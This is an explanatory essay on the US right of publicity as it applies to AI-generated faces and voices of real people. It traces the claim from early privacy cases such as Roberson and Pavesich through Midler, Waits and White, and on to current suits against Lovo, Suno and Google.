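# The right of publicity and AI-generated likenesses of real people

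## The legal claim and the companies behind an AI likeness

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control the use, usually commercial, of their identity. In the United States, it rests mainly on state law. Defendants have typically been advertisers that used a famous person's face without permission or hired a singer to imitate a more famous one. Courts and legislatures developed the claim from privacy law during the twentieth century, well before software could generate a convincing face or voice on request.

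Generative AI models learn from large collections of existing material to produce new images, sound, video or text, and the general public can now use them. In April 2023, a song imitating the musicians Drake and The Weeknd drew more than fifteen million views on social media. Neither artist knew about the song before its release. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) opens with this example and uses the term "digital replica" for any video, image or recording that realistically but falsely depicts an individual.

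An advertiser that hires a lookalike chooses whom to imitate, makes the advert and publishes it. With an AI likeness (an AI-generated representation from which people can recognise a particular person), two or three companies and a member of the public may share those steps, and it is often unclear which of them has used the person's identity in the legal sense.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

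The usual claim has five parts, which Quinn Emanuel's *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023), a law firm's memorandum, groups into four by treating the first two as one:

1. The plaintiff is identifiable from a name, face, voice or other trait.
2. The defendant used that identity.
3. The use worked to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise".
4. The plaintiff did not consent.
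5. The plaintiff suffered an injury as a result, such as the loss of a licence fee.

A plaintiff may also have to show that the defendant knowingly used the identity and that the use was directly connected to a commercial purpose. Both are easy to show against an advertiser that hired a lookalike, but a company whose model learned a face from among millions of photographs can more easily dispute them.

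The boundaries of the right of publicity "vary widely from state to state", according to Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who maintains a guide to these laws. Quinn Emanuel counted about 36 states that recognised the claim in 2023. The legal scholars Post and Rothman describe the wrong broadly as taking a person's identity for the defendant's "use or benefit", but many state laws reach only commercial uses such as advertising and merchandise. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Illinois protects any attribute that identifies someone to an ordinary viewer or listener, while Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had no right of publicity in 2024. Protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 years in Indiana, and indefinitely in Tennessee as long as someone keeps exploiting the identity.

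These differences between state laws affect anyone who sues an AI company with customers across the country. In August 2026 the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery brought a class action against Suno, which generates songs from written requests. Suno objected that the four original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs responded in November by adding 16 more, including living musicians from ten further states, and now rely on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. The judge then denied Suno's motion to dismiss because it addressed the earlier complaint, which the new one had replaced, so the court has not yet ruled on whether the claims are valid.

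The right of publicity differs from three related areas of law. Copyright protects works such as photographs and recordings. A face or a voice is not a work, so imitating a voice in a new recording does not by itself infringe copyright. Trademark law and the related federal claim of false endorsement require a likelihood of confusion about who made or approved a product, which a publicity claim generally does not. Defamation law protects reputation against false statements, while a publicity claim can succeed even when the use is true and flattering.

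### The four parties

The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a software product or service that incorporates one or more models and is ready for ordinary people to use. Different companies may be responsible for each. A model developer trains a generative model and releases it or sells access to it. An app operator offers the public a product that uses such a model to make images, video or speech. The user asks for the output and may then publish it. A hosting platform lets users publish material, whether or not the platform generated it. The term covers social networks and also sites like Civitai, where people share image models for others to download.

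One company can be several of these at once. Suno trains its own models and runs the app that sells the songs, so a plaintiff doesn't need to work out which part of the business did what. In other cases, two companies may share a single role. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven commercial image models and accessed those developed by Stability AI through Amazon's Bedrock service. The study treated everything between the request and the picture as "the model", so its results show that a request failed but not whose filter stopped it.

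The user who makes an AI likeness can be a business as well as a private individual. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a case in which a lifestyle influencer had agreed to be a brand ambassador for an underwear company, EBY. She alleges that EBY used AI to make a false version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. A named company with an address is easy to sue, but many users are harder to identify or reach. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024) quotes the Copyright Office's warning that people who spread replicas may be "anonymous or unreachable". Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to pursue the companies behind the likeness rather than the user.

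### Four ways to make a likeness

The way an AI likeness is generated matters because it determines who put the person's identity into the system and who had a chance to prevent the system from producing the likeness.

An image model can produce a real person's face from the name alone if its training data contained enough pictures of that person. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with the names of 1,269 public figures, ranging from world-famous to obscure. It generated four pictures per name and used face-recognition software to compare them with a real photograph. The generated face tended to be closer to the real one when the person's Wikipedia page had more readers, though the correlation was moderate (between 0.36 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect). When "Jodie Foster" was changed to "Jolie Fuster", the models produced a plausible woman who does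 not exist instead of the actress. For the least famous tenth of the list, the study's method could barely distinguish the models' responses to real and altered names. An earlier study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), similarly found that imitation scores were near zero for people with few training images and rose with the number of images. All four models in *NAMESAKES* date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be able to reproduce more faces.

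On this route the developer supplies the identity when it gathers the training data, usually without singling anyone out, and the user supplies only the name. The developer can remove pictures or names before training. After that, the developer or the app operator can check the request before the model runs, or check the picture before the user sees it. Google does both for celebrities, according to its own guidelines. Such filters are common, but they let some material through. In March 2026 all eleven commercial models tested by Hoag and colleagues refused some requests, but every model in the tests still readily produced recognisable material, which included logos and cartoon characters as well as celebrities.

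Suno has described its filter in two ways. Its spokesperson told reporters covering the Isbell case that current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that when the holders of Presley's rights sued in November 2026, the company stated that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names. The difference between rewriting a name and rejecting it could matter in court. The Isbell plaintiffs allege that prompts naming the musician Franz Nicolay still produce accordion-led folk-punk, which is roughly what one would expect if the software had replaced his name with a description. They also allege that a request for the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced lyrics containing his name, accent included, which a general description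 of his music would not explain.

A user can also upload a photograph or a voice recording and ask the app to use the face or voice in something new. The person need not be famous, because the user supplies the likeness. The app operator receives the file and so has the best opportunity to stop the output. Suno says that it works with outside firms to screen uploaded audio. Such screening probably works better for famous people, since a service can compare an upload with well-known recordings but has nothing to compare with a snapshot of somebody's neighbour. In some apps, the operator supplies the celebrity and the user uploads their own face. The face-swapping app Reface, as Quinn Emanuel describes it, let users put their faces into clips of well-known people from a searchable catalogue.

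The third route is fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on a small set of examples, here pictures or recordings of one person. It is most common with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, so a good home computer can do it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes are enough. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models for depicting particular real people, most of them on Civitai. These models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

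Whoever fine-tunes the model supplies the identity. The original developer can do little by then. Hawkins and colleagues note that filters often fail on open models because users can run them locally without restrictions. A hosting platform can refuse to distribute the tuned model, as Civitai eventually did when it banned models of real people. The ban makes such models harder to find, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that earlier copies may remain on users' machines, pass through private channels or reappear on other sites.

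Finally, a product may come with a ready-made voice or face that resembles someone. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, professional voice actors allege that they sold recordings on the freelance marketplace Fiverr after buyers assured them that the files were for internal, academic or test use. They say Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated speech, then used the files to train its model and offered copies of their voices to customers under false names. The court let their New York publicity claim proceed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Business of AI Avatars*. If the allegations are true, Lovo supplied the identity and only Lovo could have stopped the output, because a customer who picks a voice from a menu cannot know whose it is. A resemblance can also be accidental. The online retailer Shein displayed an AI-generated model who closely resembled a well-known criminal defendant, and later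 removed the images.

### A drink advert and three variants

In a hypothetical case, Company A develops a video model and Company B builds an app on it. A user types a living singer's name into the app, asks for a video in which the singer recommends a drink, and posts the result on a social network. The singer did not agree to any of this.

Adverts like this already exist. In 2023 Tom Hanks complained about one in which an AI version of him promoted a dental plan. Rothman wrote, in comments cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, that such an advert gives rise to a "straightforward" lawsuit under state publicity law, leaving aside jurisdiction. That seems right for a claim against whoever runs the advert, because the singer is identifiable, the video uses the singer's face to sell something, and the singer has lost an endorsement fee. The claim against the companies is less obvious. Company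 A's model learned the singer's face, but A may never have seen the request. Company B took the request and returned the video, perhaps for a subscription fee that had nothing to do with the singer. The social network showed the video to the public and may have sold advertising beside it.

Three changes to the facts test different parts of the claim.

| Case | What the user makes | Where the identity comes from | Who could stop it before posting |
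|---|---|---|---|
| Drink advert | A video of a living singer recommending a drink | Company A's training data, prompted by the singer's name | Company A or company B |
| Political satire | A video mocking a serving politician | Company A's training data, prompted by the politician's name | Company A or company B |
| Private person | A video of a neighbour recommending the drink | A photograph that the user uploads | Mainly company B |
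| Open-weight voice | An audio advert in the singer's voice | Recordings on which the user fine-tunes a downloaded speech model | Only the user |

The satire uses the same app and technical route as the drink advert, but it sells nothing and comments on public affairs, so the constitutional protection of speech is an obstacle to any liability. A filter that blocks every famous name would stop both videos.

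The law may not protect the neighbour, whose face has no market price. Rothman notes that many states let anyone bring a publicity claim, not only people who make a living from their identity. Even so, the neighbour may struggle to prove a financial loss, and the list of celebrity names in company B's filter does not protect them.

There is no company B in the cloned voice example. The developer released the speech model to the public and cannot control how the user runs it on their own computer. If the user is anonymous, the singer can ask the social network to take the recording down, but may have nobody to sue except the developer, which never handled the singer's voice.

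## From a privacy wrong to a property right

The singer's face, unlike the neighbour's, has a market price. How much this matters in law depends on what the right of publicity is for. American courts first treated an unauthorised advert as an injury to the person in the picture. From the 1950s, they increasingly treated it as taking something valuable that the person owned. Current law contains both ideas, and they give different answers about who can sue, whether a company can buy the right and whether it survives the person's death.

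### Portraits without permission

George Eastman began selling the Kodak, the first commercially successful portable camera, in 1888. Until then, most people had to sit for a photograph, and a sitter could rely on contract law if the photographer misused the picture. That same year, an English court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling copies of a customer's portrait, which had appeared on Christmas cards, because this broke an implied term of their agreement. But someone photographed by a stranger in the street had no agreement to enforce.

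In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890) proposed a new legal claim to fill the gap. They started from cases in which courts had stopped people from publishing private letters, diaries and etchings. The judges had mostly said they were protecting property, but Warren and Brandeis thought property could not explain the results. If a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, nobody may publish the entry or the fact it records. The law must therefore protect the private event as well as the writing, and nobody owns an event the way an author owns a poem. Courts also protected dull letters as fully as good literature, so market value could not be the reason.

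In "The Right to Privacy" (1890), Warren and Brandeis concluded that the underlying principle was "that of an inviolate personality" and that it covered a person's appearance as well as their words. They accepted that matters of public interest would stay open to discussion and that anyone who agreed to publication would lose the right to object. Truth would be no defence, because the complaint was about exposure rather than falsehood.

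The New York Court of Appeals rejected their proposal in an early case, *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). According to Abigail Roberson's complaint, a flour company and a box manufacturer had printed about 25,000 copies of her portrait under the words "Flour of the Family", and the posters hung in shops and saloons. People who recognised her jeered, and she became ill from the shock. She asked for $15,000 and an order to stop the printing. The portrait was a good likeness, and she did not claim that it misrepresented her.

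Four of the seven judges ruled against her. They found no precedent for a right to be let alone, and they feared that it would logically extend beyond pictures to written descriptions, remarks about someone's looks and even insults, leading to lawsuits "bordering upon the absurd". Chief Judge Parker suggested that the legislature could instead forbid the use of a person's name or picture in advertising, a narrow rule that would leave the rest of the law undisturbed. Judge Gray's dissent contained both later versions of the claim, injury and ownership. He thought that the display could hurt more than a physical assault, and he also wrote that "if her face or her portraiture has a value, the value is hers exclusively".

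The decision caused widespread outrage. *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear's legal history and proposal for reform, recounts that New York's legislature passed a privacy statute less than a year later, in 1903. The statute, which remains largely unchanged, forbade using a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The limit to advertising and trade addressed Parker's fear of endless lawsuits. It did not reflect a belief that only financial harm matters, since Roberson had complained of humiliation.

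In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia recognized a right of privacy without a statute. Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, had found his photograph in a newspaper advert beside a picture of a sickly, badly dressed man. The caption quoted him as saying that he had bought life insurance while he was healthy, but he had no policy with the company. Its agent had obtained the negative from a photographer. The court unanimously rejected the *Roberson* majority's reasoning and adopted Gray's. It derived the right from natural law and treated it as part of personal liberty, which includes choosing when to appear before the public and when to withdraw.

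Two parts of the ruling are directly relevant to AI likenesses. Pavesich did not have to prove a financial loss, and proving one is the neighbour's main difficulty today. The court also held that consent for one purpose does not extend to others. A person who sits for a portrait has not agreed to advertise insurance, and the neighbour could argue that sharing a snapshot with friends was not permission to use it in a drink advert.

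### The chewing gum contracts

A privacy claim suited Roberson and Pavesich better than it suited celebrities. Courts doubted that people who sought publicity could be harmed by receiving it. Also, only the person pictured could bring the claim, so a company that had paid for exclusive use of a celebrity's likeness could not bring it against a competitor.

That second problem came before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Haelan sold chewing gum and had contracts with baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs. As the court described the facts, Topps, a rival that knew about these contracts, deliberately induced players to sign with it as well. Topps argued that the players had nothing to transfer because each had only a personal right "not to have his feelings hurt" (quoted in Rosenthal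 and Werbin). On this view, Haelan's contracts were merely promises by the players not to sue it.

Judge Jerome Frank disagreed, holding that a person has, "in addition to and independent of" privacy, a right in the publicity value of their photograph, and can grant one company the exclusive privilege of using it. He called this a "right of publicity". Frank reasoned that actors and ball-players expected to be paid for advertising, and that advertisers would usually pay little for a picture that any competitor could also use. The dispute was between two companies over who could use the players' photographs. The players had agreed to both deals, so their feelings were not at issue.

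The legal scholar Melville Nimmer turned the ruling into a theory in a 1954 article, *The Right of Publicity*. According to Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, Nimmer wanted courts to set the boundaries of the right based on "the economic reality of pecuniary values inherent in publicity" and the failure of older claims to protect those values. He had the needs of Broadway and Hollywood in mind, and he thought celebrities worried about economic control of their public image rather than about their dignity.

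William Prosser, the leading American writer on torts (civil wrongs), kept the older version alive. In 1960 he sorted the privacy cases into four wrongs:

1. Intruding on someone's seclusion or private affairs.
2. Publicly disclosing embarrassing private facts.
3. Placing someone in a false light in the public eye.
4. Appropriating someone's name or likeness.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, adopted this list in 1977 in its *Restatement* of tort law, which courts often rely on. Its version of the fourth wrong covers a use for the defendant's own benefit, which, according to an official comment, need not be commercial. An appropriation claim could therefore help the neighbour in ways that Nimmer's right would not. Some states treat appropriation and the right of publicity as separate claims, and others as one.

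California has both a judge-made claim, which extends to uses for non-commercial advantage, and a statute. The statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, dates from 1971 and covers the knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising. It sets a minimum award of $750, so a plaintiff who cannot prove a loss can still recover damages.

Property language became much more common after 1977, when the U.S. Supreme Court compared the right of publicity to patents and copyrights in *Zacchini*, a case about a human cannonball. Goodyear searched a legal database for decisions that mentioned the right of publicity near the words "intellectual property". Of the 227 results, 207 dated from 2000 or later, and only 11 used the word "dignity". The search favoured property language because it covered only cases that mentioned intellectual property. Even so,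 the scarcity of references to dignity suggests that judges who think of the right as property rarely consider its older purpose.

The change mattered most after a person's death. A privacy claim normally ends then, because a dead person cannot have hurt feelings, but property passes to heirs. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to recognise an inheritable right in a Tennessee case about Elvis Presley, reasoning that the common law had not widely accepted one. Legislatures often created the right where courts had not. After judges rejected the idea in Ohio, the state's legislature created a right lasting 60 years after death, and New York's added a 40-year right in 2020. Quinn Emanuel counted about 25 states with some right after death by 2023.

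### Four reasons for having the right

Defenders of the right of publicity usually appeal to dignity, reward for labour, incentives to create or protection from deception. They often combine these justifications, but the four lead to different laws.

On the dignity view, an advert that makes a singer appear to endorse a drink without consent wrongs the singer by putting words into their mouth. Doing this to a private person wrongs them in the same way, perhaps more severely, because they never chose a public life. Fame affects the market value of a person's likeness, but not their interest in deciding what to say and where to appear. The practical difficulty is that a court must put a figure on the injury.

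The labour argument draws on the philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what they produce by their work. It fits the singer well, since the singer spent years becoming famous and the drink seller profits without having contributed. It fits the neighbour badly, because the neighbour has done nothing to make their face valuable to advertisers. Some famous people haven't worked for their fame either, such as the criminal defendant whose face seemed to appear on Shein's AI model and who was famous because he had been prosecuted. Warren and Brandeis had already rejected labour as a test, pointing out that behaving well in daily life may take more effort than painting a picture.

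The incentive argument is that performers will invest more in future work if other people cannot take the proceeds. The Supreme Court made this argument when it compared the right of publicity to patents and copyrights. A single lost endorsement seems unlikely to discourage anyone from singing. The argument is stronger when the AI likeness replaces the performance itself, for instance if listeners choose synthetic songs in a singer's voice over the singer's own recordings. There is almost no incentive argument for protecting a private person, such as a neighbour, whose likeness would exist without any financial reward.

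Protection from deception mainly serves the audience. Fans may buy the drink because they believe the singer recommends it. Strangers who see the neighbour's video are also misled if they take it for a real customer's opinion, but an invented face would mislead them just as much, so their complaint has little to do with the neighbour. Acquaintances, however, may draw false conclusions about the person shown. The Supreme Court of Georgia thought that people who knew Pavesich had no policy might conclude that he had lied, perhaps for money. Clearly labelling the video as AI-generated would largely answer the deception objection but leave the other three in place.

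The justifications also differ on the features that made the right of publicity resemble property:

| Justification | Outright sale | Inheritance | Cover for unknown people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | No, only consent to particular uses | Weak, though relatives may be distressed | Yes, on equal terms |
| Reward for labour | Yes, as with other products of work | Yes | Only if they have made their identity valuable |
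| Incentive to create | Yes, because buyers will pay for it | Weak, since distant income adds little incentive | Rarely |
| Protection from deception | Only if the person still approves endorsements | Weak, unless viewers would assume the family agreed | Partly, where acquaintances are misled |

Only the labour argument clearly supports both sale and inheritance, but it is among the weakest explanations of why the law should protect the neighbour. A state that gives everyone a right they can sell and leave to their heirs therefore needs several justifications. Mundy-Jackson suggests that the need for so many may be a sign that the property view is weak. Courts have not followed that view consistently. According to Mundy-Jackson, no court has let creditors take someone's right of publicity in a bankruptcy, although Ronald Goldman's estate tried to obtain O.J. Simpson's, and courts have not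 realistically divided the right in a divorce.

### Selling control of a face

If the right of publicity is ordinary property, a person can assign it, which means transferring it completely to someone else. A licence only permits some uses, and the person remains the owner. Jennifer Rothman, whose guide to state laws was mentioned earlier, objected in her 2012 article *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* that an assignment can leave people without control over their own identity.

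If the singer had assigned every right in their face and voice to a record company at the start of their career, the company could approve the drink advert over the singer's objection. It could also stop the singer from appearing in a different advert, because the owner of the right can exclude everyone else, including the person depicted. Rothman reached the same conclusion about college athletes who signed away their rights to the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which might even have kept them out of later professional broadcasts.

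People often sign broad publicity terms. Mundy-Jackson reports that contestants on the television show *America's Got Talent* permanently give up their publicity rights, including for media not yet invented. Models routinely sign similar terms, and parents have signed them for their children. Before generative AI, a company with such a contract could reuse old footage but needed the person for anything new. Now it can create a new performance without them, so an old contract may be worth far more to the company than either side expected.

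Record companies and performers' unions can reply that licensing needs a property right. If a singer's consent is only a promise not to sue, a company in Haelan's position, which has paid for exclusive use of the singer's voice, cannot itself stop a stranger from cloning it. The company will therefore pay the singer less. The Supreme Court of Georgia accepted a version of this argument in a 1982 case about Martin Luther King Jr., saying that without assignment "full commercial exploitation of one's name and likeness is practically impossible". Sarah Howes, writing in 2019 on digital replicas and performers' livelihoods, insisted that the right "is not about hurt feelings" and should be about economics. She also pointed out that less famous performers have money at stake too, because their likenesses are taken for local adverts and tourist shops.

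This is a good argument for exclusive licences that a company can enforce against outsiders, but a weaker one for permanent sale. Haelan's contracts ran for a stated term, with options to extend, and that was enough to create the dispute. Mundy-Jackson also points to copyright, where American authors can generally reclaim rights 35 years after transferring them and the market still thrives. His other main example, the market in college athletes' names and images, is less convincing. That market, worth up to $1 billion by one 2023 estimate, grew after the NCAA loosened its control, but the association's rules had also prevented athletes from accepting such payments. The growth may have had more to do with those rules than with assignment.

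Performers' representatives have reason to worry about both unauthorised replicas and the contracts performers sign. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has called for stronger laws against such replicas and encourages members to consult it before signing contracts involving AI. In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a compromise, a federal right that people could license but not assign. The federal NO FAKES bill would also limit licences.

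### Dignity and authority

Goodyear argues that AI likenesses are a reason to restore dignity as a basis for the right of publicity. In his account, portable cameras and mass newspapers created the original problem by capturing and spreading people's images, and generative AI and the internet now do the same. He would drop the commercial-use requirement because it protects celebrities but leaves out pupils and teachers whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes. Someone who makes such an image still chooses a particular victim for some benefit, even if that benefit is revenge or sexual gratification. Money alone may not repair the harm. Goodyear would still keep the label "intellectual property", partly because online platforms may not have Section 230 immunity from intellectual property claims.

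The history supports Goodyear's account of the early claim better than his case for removing its commercial limit. *Roberson* and *Pavesich* show that the claim was about humiliation and liberty, but both plaintiffs were complaining about adverts, and New York's legislature deliberately stopped at advertising and trade. Removing that limit would revive Chief Judge Parker's question about where the claim ends. Goodyear answers that constitutional protection for speech supplies the limit, which places much of the burden on judges deciding individual cases.

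Goodyear focuses mainly on images that spread. In the philosophical paper *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) asks whether making such an image can be wrong even if nobody else ever sees it. His example is a person who uses public photographs to make a sexual deepfake that no one else, including its subject, can ever discover. The subject loses no money, reputation or peace of mind, yet many people think the maker has done something wrong.

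Kirkpatrick argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their face and voice. Violating that interest wrongs them even if it does no further harm, just as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without damaging the land. He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque for a debt that the victim owes. The amount is correct, but the victim did not authorise the payment. Similarly, software that generates a new performance from someone's face makes them appear to act when they have not chosen to. Consent removes the wrong, but labelling the result as fake does not, because the wrong lies in using the face as raw material. On this account, the drink advert wrongs the singer and the neighbour equally, and the neighbour need not show any lost income.

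Kirkpatrick separates depiction from simulation so that his theory still permits ordinary pictures. A painter or cartoonist interprets a person through their own skill, while a deepfake processes the person's features to produce something that passes for their presence. He accepts that some readers will instead see the private deepfake as an extension of fantasy. The distinction is also hard to apply to the cases in this field. A human impressionist and a voice model could produce nearly identical adverts and cost the singer the same fee, yet only the model has processed recordings of the singer. Under it, a drawn caricature of a politician would be acceptable, but a realistic AI video making the same joke would wrong the politician even if every viewer knew it was fake.

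Kirkpatrick also writes about "the creator" of a deepfake as though one person did all the work. That describes the user who uploads the neighbour's photograph reasonably well. It applies less clearly to a user who types the singer's name, because company A had used the singer's face to train a model that makes new images before anyone asked for an advert.

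## Voice, imitation and what counts as a person's identity

Whatever theory of the right a court adopts, the plaintiff must be recognisable in the material they complain about. Identity here means whatever lets other people pick out one particular person. It is usually a name or a face, but a voice or a combination of smaller clues can be enough. Abigail Roberson and Paolo Pavesich met this requirement easily because the advertisers had printed their photographs. In the drink advert, however, the app generated a new video, and no part of it is a recording of the singer. The singer's claim therefore depends on a court treating an imitation as a use of their identity.

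Courts moved towards that view gradually. In 1974 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a claim by the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher over a cigarette advert that showed his car. Viewers could not make out his face, and the advertiser had changed the car's number, but some people recognised its unusual markings and assumed he was driving. Ten years later, New York's highest court let a mother and her young daughter sue over an advert that showed them from behind while bathing. The woman's husband had recognised them. Both adverts used real photographs, so neither court had to rule on imitation.

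### Two singers and their imitators

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making television commercials for Ford with popular songs of the 1970s. It asked Bette Midler's manager whether she would take part, and he refused. The agency had a licence for "Do You Want to Dance", which Midler had recorded in 1973. It therefore hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told Hedwig to sound as much like the record as she could. The advert did not name or show Midler, but people told her it sounded exactly like her.

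In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that Midler could not rely on California's statute, section 3344, because it covered only a person's actual voice and the advert used the voice of an imitator, Ula Hedwig. But the court held that under the state's judge-made law, a singer can sue if her voice is distinctive and widely known and the defendant deliberately imitated it to sell a product. Judge John Noonan wrote that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity," though he added that not every vocal imitation in an advert would be unlawful. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the advertising agency.

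The second case concerned Tom Waits, who had publicly refused to appear in adverts. Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, modelled a radio jingle for a new flavour of Doritos on Waits's "Step Right Up", a song that makes fun of advertising. It hired a musician who had perfected an imitation of his rasping voice. A lawyer warned the agency that Waits might sue. The agency recorded a second version that sounded less like him, but Frito-Lay chose the closer imitation after the agency promised to cover any liability.

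The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation. The compensation included $200,000 for distress and $100,000 for the market value of his services. Nimmer had designed the right of publicity around economic value, but this jury thought the larger injury was to Waits's feelings. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the compensation and punitive damages but struck out a further $100,000 awarded under federal trademark law, because it compensated him twice for the same loss.

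The trial judge in *Waits* also made the test more exact by instructing the jury to find for Waits only if people who knew his voice would believe that he was singing. An advert that merely reminded them of him was not enough. The defendants wanted the judge to add that a singer is not widely known if only his fans recognise him. The judge refused, and the Ninth Circuit approved the refusal, reasoning that fame is a matter of degree and can affect the size of the award instead.

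### A robot in a wig

In *White v. Samsung Electronics* (1992), the Ninth Circuit extended the right of publicity to an advert that would not have fooled anyone. The advert, for video recorders, showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption was "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, who turned the letters on the real show, had not consented or been paid.

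The court held that a robot with obviously mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but it let her common-law claim proceed because advertisers could otherwise avoid liability by finding new ways to refer to a celebrity. Together, the ad's details pointed to White, even though many women wear blonde wigs and evening gowns. The defendants themselves called it the "Vanna White" ad. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994.

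When the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, joined by two colleagues. He objected that the court had made it unlawful merely "to remind the public of a celebrity". He argued that it was mainly the game-show set that reminded viewers of White, so the ruling gave her an exclusive right in what she did for a living. He also thought the ruling would take too much from everyone else, because new work often borrows from popular culture or mocks it. Copyright allows for this through limits such as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but he saw no comparable limits in White's new right.

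Kozinski's objection is persuasive as a criticism of liability for evocation, which has no obvious limit. It is much weaker against the rulings for Midler and Waits, whose imitators were supposed to make listeners think they were hearing the real singer. The difference also matters in practice for AI companies, which can compare a generated face or voice with recordings of famous people but have no similar way to check whether a robot, a wig and a letter board will together remind people of someone.

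Most disputes about cloned voices do not need the broader theory in *White*. The plaintiffs claim that listeners would take the software for them.

### The voice actors and Lovo

Unlike Midler and Waits, the voice actors who sued the speech company Lovo, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, are not celebrities, and software rather than a person imitated them. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), decided in July 2025, the judge assumed that their allegations were true and considered which claims could proceed on that basis.

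According to the complaint, the Fiverr buyers who had promised limited use were working for Lovo. Lovo's lawyers later identified the anonymous user who paid Lehrman $1,200 as a Lovo employee, and the one who paid Sage $400 was allegedly a co-founder. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with an artificial narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling that voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors.

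The actors brought sixteen claims, with mixed results:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's publicity statute | Proceeds | The clones are recognisable, and Lovo used them in advertising and trade |
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | The buyers' messages promised limited use |
| New York consumer protection law | Proceeds | Lovo promised its customers commercial rights that it may not have had |
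| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Proceeds | Lovo played part of the actual recording to promote itself |
| Copyright, based on training | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, based on the clones | Dismissed | A new recording may imitate the sounds of an old one |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who had made it |
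| Fraud | Dismissed | It largely repeated the contract claim |
| Other common-law claims, such as unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The publicity statute displaces them |

Lovo's main defence to the publicity claim relied on a section that the New York legislature had recently added on digital replicas of dead people. Lovo argued that the legislature must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken disagreed because the older statute already protected living people, so the legislature had no need to mention them again. In 2018, in a case that the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video-game character, New York's highest court had accepted that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under that statute.

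The *Lohan* case concerned images, so Oetken still had to explain why the same reasoning applied to sound. He relied on the statute's purpose of protecting a person's identity. In the case of the mother and daughter, New York's highest court had looked at "the quality and quantity of the identifiable characteristics" rather than at whether a face was visible. He thought "voice" was, if anything, broader than "picture", because it does not refer to a particular medium. Excluding voice clones from the statute would allow companies to take people's identities freely, using software that can make a voice say anything indefinitely.

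Lehrman and Sage did not have to be famous to bring their claims. They supplied statements from professionals who recognised the clones, and Lovo had advertised its voices as "practically indistinguishable" from real ones. Giving the clones invented names did not help Lovo. New York law usually allows fictional characters who share a few traits with a real person, but Lovo had allegedly copied each actor's whole voice.

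The California and New York statutes both use the word "voice". The Ninth Circuit limited the word to the person's actual voice in *Midler*, while Oetken applied it to a clone. The two readings may be compatible, because a clone is arguably closer to the plaintiff's actual voice than a human imitation is. Hedwig imitated Midler with her own voice, while Lovo allegedly built its clones from the plaintiffs' recordings. If courts accept that distinction, how a company made its artificial voice will matter a great deal.

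### The podcast host and Google

David Greene presented *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for almost a decade. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews to NotebookLM, its tool for working with documents. The feature turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two artificial hosts. Greene alleges in his complaint, *Greene v. Google LLC* (Greene, 2026), that the default male host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that journalists and users contacted him after noticing the resemblance.

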